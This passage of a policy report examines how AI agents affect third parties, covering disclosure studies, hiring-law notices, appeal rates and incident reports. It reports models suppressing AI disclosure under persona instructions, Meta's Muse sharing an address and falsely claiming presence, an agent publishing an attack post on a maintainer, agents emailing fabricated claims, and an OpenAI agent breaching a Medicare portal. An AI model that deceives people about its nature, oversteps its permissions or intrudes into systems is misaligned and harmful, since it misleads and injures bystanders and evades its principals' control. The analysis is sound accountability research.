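Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidate agents. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, use outside tools to change things, and handle varied tasks. It also had to be popular or come from a major developer, and it had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without programming skills. The 30 that qualified by the end of 2025 were 12 chat assistants (such as ChatGPT Agent), 5 browser agents (such as Perplexity's Comet), and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

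The researchers read documentation, websites and demos but did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The paper summarises its result by saying that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI. The evidence does not support a claim that strong, because an agent may identify itself even if no document mentions it. The other nine agents have a documented default, but it is not necessarily to disclose.

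The business platforms generally leave disclosure to their customers. A shop that builds a refund agent on such a platform and runs it under its own name may well be the agent's provider under the AI Act, which would make the shop responsible for disclosure. A shop that thinks it is only renting software could easily miss this.

Websites can recognise some agents by technical means. Seven of the 30 agents use a published, stable software name and set of internet addresses when they request pages. Six others look like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. The company Browser Use advertises that its agent browses "like a human".

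A restaurant's booking site could use these details to tell a known assistant from a reseller's bot, but Ana can't use them because she sees only the text of a message. The index also leaves out single-purpose products, such as an airline's refund agent, although many customers deal with them.

### What models answer when someone asks

The European Commission's guidelines require an AI system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks. *RealityTest* (2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, examined how people ask and how models answer. In its survey of 503 British adults, 63% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human, mostly in customer service.

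The researchers then gave 784 people in 49 countries short scenarios and asked what they would say to find out whether the other party was human. Only 31% of the replies asked directly. Another 18% asked about the other party's life or background, and 11% asked for something a machine might be unable to do, such as a video call. The largest group, 37%, did not explicitly test whether the other party was human. Some of these participants misunderstood the task, but others tried to check in another way or broke off the conversation. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real person. Ana might hesitate to ask a polite buyer for the same reason.

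In the main test, 17 text models and 6 speech models played roles such as a bank's customer service agent. Their instructions did not mention disclosure, and the researchers asked only direct questions. The text models clearly identified themselves as AI in 8% to 92% of answers, and the speech models in 10% to 57%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 92%, GPT-5.1 86% and GPT-4o 13%. Four models were tested in both text and speech and disclosed slightly less often in speech, but the spoken and written questions differed.

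The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. A company that tests its agent only by repeating the question "Are you an AI?" may therefore get a misleadingly good result.

Instructions could change the answers even more. The researchers tested this on the three best text models and the three best speech models:

| Instructions to the model | Answers that clearly disclosed AI |
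|---|---|
| None | 75–91% |
| A role to play | 52–78% |
| A role, plus "Never say you are AI" | 3–27% |

With that one added sentence, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% to below 5%. *Disclosure By Design* (2026), an earlier test of voice models, also found that instructions could suppress disclosure. It used a small set of artificial questions in English.

*RealityTest* counts evasive answers as failures, so a score of 5% does not mean that the model claimed to be human the other 95% of the time. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy forbids Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, but less clearly forbids changing the subject. An evasion is better than a lie for the person asking, but still leaves them without an answer.

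Scammers have a reason to suppress disclosure. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 with instructions to keep up a human persona. Researchers asked each model five questions, 20 times each, including "Are you a bot?" None of the 300 answers disclosed that the speaker was an AI.

A company can also make its agent much more likely to disclose that it is an AI by adding one sentence to its instructions. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked sixteen downloadable models how they had acquired their knowledge. With neutral instructions, they acknowledged being AI in over 99% of answers. When they played professionals such as a financial adviser or a neurosurgeon, the figure was 36%. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the neurosurgeon's rate from 23% to 67%,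 whereas a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26% in the same experiment. These rates are not comparable with those in *RealityTest* because Diep never asked outright whether the speaker was an AI.

All these researchers wrote the models' instructions themselves. A live service might have a clear label above the chat window, which would inform most people even if the model evaded the question. The tests also came before 2 August 2026, when national authorities became able to enforce Article 50, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The tests show how easily a product could break the rule, but someone would have to contact live services and record what they disclose to find out how many products do.

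### New York's notices to job applicants

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit for racial and gender bias, publish a summary, and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

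These numbers are consistent with widespread violations of the law but don't prove them. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each judges for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent to applicants later.

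Some of the missing reports were probably violations. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. Publishing a bad result could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, which may worry an employer more than a fine of up to $1,500 a day.

The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems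 in the same documents. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Article 50(1) gives companies less room to decide that it doesn't apply to them, since it doesn't depend on how heavily anyone relies on the AI. But, as with the New York law, people who receive no notice can't easily tell whether they should have received one, so an authority that waits for complaints will hear mainly from people who found out by accident.

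### What public documents say about appeals

In their review of 63 public sources, Shi and DiFranzo coded how clearly each one described various features of an agent system, including ways to challenge what the agent did:

| Feature | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 |
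| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Their coding rules were strict. For recovery, a source had to describe a way to undo, compensate for or otherwise repair an effect outside the system. Retrying the same task didn't count. For contestability, a source had to describe how a person could challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy. A feedback form with no documented review scored as partial or unclear. The only source that met the contestability standard was a general proposal for designing contestable AI, which did not describe an agent in use.

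The choice of sources explains some of the gap between 37 and 1. Shi and DiFranzo selected sources with detailed technical descriptions, and 46 of the 63 are research papers. A paper that tests whether an agent can change airline bookings has to explain what the agent did, but has no reason to describe the airline's complaints department. The pattern also appears in the other 17 sources, such as product documentation and engineering notes. Nine of them clearly described traces, one contestability and none recovery. But 17 is a small group, and one main coder classified everything, with no second person to check how reproducible the judgments were.

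The review is therefore good evidence that technical literature about agents seldom explains how an affected person can object. Companies' actual procedures may be better or worse than what they publish, so the review is weak evidence about those.

### How often people appeal

American health insurers have to publish data on appeals, which show how often people use a formal route to challenge a decision. In *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), the health policy organisation KFF analysed plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 85 million claims for care from providers in their networks, and patients appealed about 263,000 of them, or three in every thousand.

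People appeal more often when an insurer refuses prior authorisation, meaning approval before treatment. In Medicare Advantage, private plans mainly for older Americans, they appealed 11.5% of these refusals in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the latest results, for 2025, on non-urgent requests to the largest insurers. Those insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

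| Type of decision | Year | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov, claims after treatment | 2024 | 0.3% | About a third |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, including partial successes |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation | 2025 | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (for people with low incomes), prior authorisation | 2025 | Not published | 47% |
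| HealthCare.gov, prior authorisation | 2025 | Not published | 43% |

The two Medicare Advantage success rates cover different insurers and requests, so they don't show that appeals became harder to win.

People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and an appeal may succeed because the doctor has now sent a missing document, so the figures don't show that two thirds of all Medicare Advantage refusals in 2025 were mistakes. But they do make it hard to assume that people who don't appeal agree with the refusal. In KFF's 2023 survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure.

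If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two programmes. The inspector general of the federal health department has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more carefully the first time. A company that lets customers appeal against its agent's decisions could likewise automatically send a sample of rejected appeals to an outside reviewer.

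Health insurance is only a partial guide to agents. The data don't separate decisions made by software from those made by people. A refused operation also matters far more than a refused refund, and patients often have a doctor who can argue for them, which suggests that customers would appeal against an agent's decisions even less often. But objecting to an agent could be as easy as typing "I disagree" in the same chat, if the company sends that message to a reviewer.

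How much a right of review achieves depends heavily on how many people appeal. In the earlier example of a shop that refuses 10,000 refunds of €30, 800 customers objected and review returned half of the €15,000 the shop owed. At the HealthCare.gov appeal rate for claims, only 31 customers would object. If a third of them won, the shop would pay back about €300 and keep more than €14,000 it owed.

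### Finding the people who were wrongly refused

Researchers could use test customers to check whether an appeals route works, which would reveal much more than reading shops' policies. They might buy from 200 online shops, return the goods on time, and ask each shop's agent for a refund. Whenever an agent refused, they would ask whether it was an AI, request a review, and record who answered and how long it took. However, real customers may give up after a second unhelpful reply because, unlike test customers, they aren't paid to persist and may not be sure they are in the right.

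The results would still show only whether review is available, not how much harm the agent does. A shop without an appeals route may rarely make mistakes, and thousands of people wrongly refused by a shop with an excellent one may never use it. To estimate harm, a reviewer needs a random sample of the agent's refusals, including those nobody challenged. If 25 of 500 sampled refusals are wrong, the error rate is probably between 3% and 7%, and the reviewer can estimate how much money the shop owes.

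Usually only the company, or a regulator with access to its records, can draw that sample. The sample would also miss bystanders. If a bot books a restaurant's last table and resells it, the restaurant's records show an ordinary booking and don't include the diners who couldn't get a table.

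## Incident reports: what happened to people when an agent went wrong

Most people harmed by an agent never appear in any public record. A few cases from 2025 and 2026 became public in enough detail to show what the affected people knew, whom they could hold responsible, what record they had and what anyone put right.

### A keyboard buyer in Toronto

In September 2026, a man named Usman took his wife and daughter to a Toronto apartment building to collect a second-hand keyboard. The seller's Facebook Marketplace account had listed it for 15 Canadian dollars, accepted his offer of 10 and sent him the address. He arrived at about 9:15 pm and sent a photo of the door. At 9:27 the account replied "Yep, I'm here!", but nobody came down. Usman left at 9:38 and gave the seller a negative rating, according to the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly.

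The seller, a technology reviewer named Matt Robb, was not at home and knew nothing about the visit. He had let Muse, Meta's new AI agent, handle his listings for the day. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, quotes Robb's post complaining that Muse "told people my address and agreed a lowball price". Much of the published timeline comes from a summary Muse wrote for him that night.

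How far Robb had authorised this is in dispute. He had entered his address as the pickup location, told Muse to keep its messages "short, casual, and human", and chosen "Allow Always" when it asked for permission to run the listing. He took that permission to cover answering messages but not accepting offers. David Singleton of Meta's Muse team said that in similar reports Muse had turned out to have followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb replied that Muse did not ask him about this sale until the buyer had already arrived.

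According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, he also told Muse to stop sharing his address and had friends test it. Muse sent the address again, which makes a single misunderstanding about the settings a less likely explanation.

Usman didn't need to resolve any of this. He had the account's name, the street address, and messages in which the seller agreed to a price. A court might well hold Robb to that agreement, through apparent authority or by treating Muse as his tool. But Usman had lost only an evening and a five-dollar discount, which was too little to sue over. He had no way to tell from the messages that software was writing them. Meta runs both Muse and Marketplace, so it was in a good position to add a label.

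Muse sent Usman an apology from Robb's account and offered another pickup. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Robb and Usman later made amends. Meta contacted Robb to investigate, but neither Sataua nor Constantin mentions Meta contacting Usman. According to Techlicious, Meta keeps a full audit trail of what Muse does. This could show who is right about the permission, but it is a safeguard for Muse's users, and Usman isn't one of them.

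### Scott Shambaugh and the anonymous operator

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used free library for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to speed up some of Matplotlib's code. The account's website identified it as an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh declined the change because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers.

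The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post attacking him by name. The post accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping, and speculated that he felt threatened by AI. Shambaugh described the incident on his blog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

Shambaugh knew from the start that he was dealing with an AI agent, but not who was running it. The terms of GitHub, which hosts Matplotlib's code, allow automated accounts only if a human takes responsibility for them. They don't require that person to identify themselves publicly. An identifier linking the agent to its operator would have helped, but someone running an agent at home could leave it out.

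He had an unusually complete record of the agent's actions because it worked in public. He used the times of its GitHub activity to work out that it had published the post about eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of almost continuous work. That pattern suggests nobody was supervising it closely, although a person could still have ordered the post.

About a week after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a social experiment and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. They also released the instructions that set the agent's personality, which included "Don't stand down". Shambaugh could not independently check that these were the original instructions or the only ones.

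The agent published an apology, and the operator eventually shut it down. Shambaugh received no compensation. In the United States he could have sued an unnamed defendant for defamation and asked the court to order GitHub to hand over the account details. But such a lawsuit is expensive, and much of the post was opinion, which American law protects.

The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the attack that quoted Shambaugh saying things an AI tool had made up. Within days the site withdrew the article and its editor apologised. Software produced false or hostile text about Shambaugh in both the attack and the article, but the second incident ended differently, as Ars Technica had a named editor and a reputation to protect.

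### Thank-you emails from the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment run by Sage, a non-profit, in which several AI agents share a group chat and pursue goals set by the organisers. Each agent has its own computer and email account. In December 2025 the goal was to perform random acts of kindness. On Christmas Day, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, to thank him for his work. Pike responded with a furious public post.

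This case is almost the reverse of Shambaugh's. The email was signed with the names of the model and the project, and it carried a notice that the sender was an AI system. Pike could easily find the organisers. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025), by the programmer Simon Willison, reconstructs what happened from the agent activity that the project publishes. The agent had found Pike's address in the technical details of a public code change.

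Disclosure did not address Pike's objection, which was to receiving the email at all. By the time he could read the notice, the agent had already taken up his time. Willison argued that a human should approve such messages before they go out. The organisers instead told their agents not to send unsolicited email, which protects future recipients if the agents comply.

The organisers already had some warning. In November 2025 they reported that Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, and that most contained factual errors or made-up claims. Many of the emails reached nobody, but only because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

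### Eighty-three days before Australia heard from OpenAI

In 2026 several AI models broke into other organisations' systems during training or testing. These organisations had no dealings with the models' developers and usually no reason to expect a break-in. The best-documented case concerns Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November at a senator's request.

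| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, enters a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally, after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
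| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 14 September | Staff are investigating the weakness while repairing and strengthening the system |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists |

OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, which may explain why it didn't find the breach until August, but not why another 29 days passed before anyone emailed Australia. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, though a call to a senior official would probably have shortened that part.

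Once OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency knew who was responsible, which most victims of intrusions don't learn. But it had to start from OpenAI's account of what the agent had done. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or patients' records, and offered to supply supporting evidence. Patients had even less information, since they depended on a review by the company whose agent had broken in.

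Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable" (Gulf News, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then flew to Sydney to appear before a parliamentary inquiry. He told the inquiry that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

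The case exposes a gap in many data breach laws, which require the organisation whose data was accessed to report the breach. Under the GDPR, for instance, an organisation normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator after it becomes aware of a personal data breach. If only the developer of the intruding agent knows about the breach, the 72 hours don't start until the developer chooses to tell the organisation.

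### Washington's proposed notice rule

In November 2026 the attorney general of Washington State, Nick Brown, recommended in his office's annual report on data breaches that state legislators adopt a notice rule for AI agents. The rule would require businesses and organisations that use AI to tell residents if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to their personal information, according to Law360's *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access*.

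Washington State requires organisations to notify residents of data breaches. However, its definition of a breach excludes good-faith access by an organisation's "employee or agent" for the organisation's purposes, if nobody misuses the data or passes it on. Legislators wrote this exclusion with people in mind, but a company whose AI agent accesses customers' files when it shouldn't could try to rely on it. A rule for AI agents could make clear whether the exclusion applies.

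A duty worded to cover whoever runs the agent could reach a developer whose model enters someone else's system. But the developer may not know whose records its agent has read or how to contact those people, so it would also need a duty to warn the organisation that holds the records. A duty limited to a company's own files would leave the Australian gap open.

Even a broad version of the rule would probably not have required notice in any of the four cases if they had happened in Washington. Usman's problem was a false message. Robb had given Muse his address himself, so the failure was in passing it on. The agents that wrote about Shambaugh and to Pike used public information, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached personal data in Australia. The rule would instead cover people whose private records an agent reads without anyone outside the company noticing, who may be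 a larger group.

It would also produce numbers. Washington State can count large data breaches because organisations must report any that affect more than 500 residents. They reported 197 in the latest year and sent residents more than 3.5 million notices, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office's *AG's annual Data Breach Report recommends stronger protections for Washingtonians' personal information*. KIRO 7's *Data breaches hit Washington 197 times in latest attorney general report* (2026) adds that cyberattacks caused 139 of the breaches. There is no comparable count of what agents do to third parties.

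### Who gets into an incident report

| Affected party | Knew that an AI was acting? | Could find who was responsible? | Record | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usman | No | Yes, the seller | His messages | An apology, and later amends with the seller |
| Scott Shambaugh | Yes | No, the operator stayed anonymous | The agent's public activity | An apology from the agent, and its shutdown |
| Rob Pike | Yes | Yes | The email and a public log | A new instruction to the agents |
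| Services Australia | Not for 83 days | Yes, once OpenAI wrote | OpenAI's account and an offer of evidence | Repairs, an apology and new safeguards |

In Usman's case, an agent told a buyer that an absent seller was at home, so developers can no longer argue that an agent would never do this. The cases also show the limits of a remedy. Shambaugh could document nearly everything the agent did, but he still couldn't name the person behind it.

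These reports don't give a failure rate, though, and only Meta can count the pickups Muse arranges. If Muse arranged 100,000 in its first month and ten went wrong like Usman's, it may be more reliable than human sellers, who also fail to turn up. If it arranged 200 and ten went wrong, Meta should have withdrawn it.

The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Robb reviews technology for a living, Shambaugh has a blog that other programmers read, and Pike is famous in his field. Services Australia had the backing of ministers and a parliament. Usman had no such audience, and the public knows about his evening only because Robb, whose agent misled him, wrote about it. Without that post, Usman would have had a story about a rude seller and no reason to report it as a failure of AI. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a partial exception, since an ordinary customer brought it, but it became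 known because the tribunal publishes its decisions.

This bias probably makes the remedies look better than they usually are. OpenAI sent an executive to Sydney because a government was angry, and Meta contacted Robb after his complaint had spread online. Someone with the same complaint but few followers would be more likely to get an automated reply.

Journalists also tend to tell these stories from the user's side. Sataua's headline presents the danger as a stranger arriving at a man's house. The stranger was a father who had come with his family to buy a keyboard, at a time and place confirmed through the seller's account.
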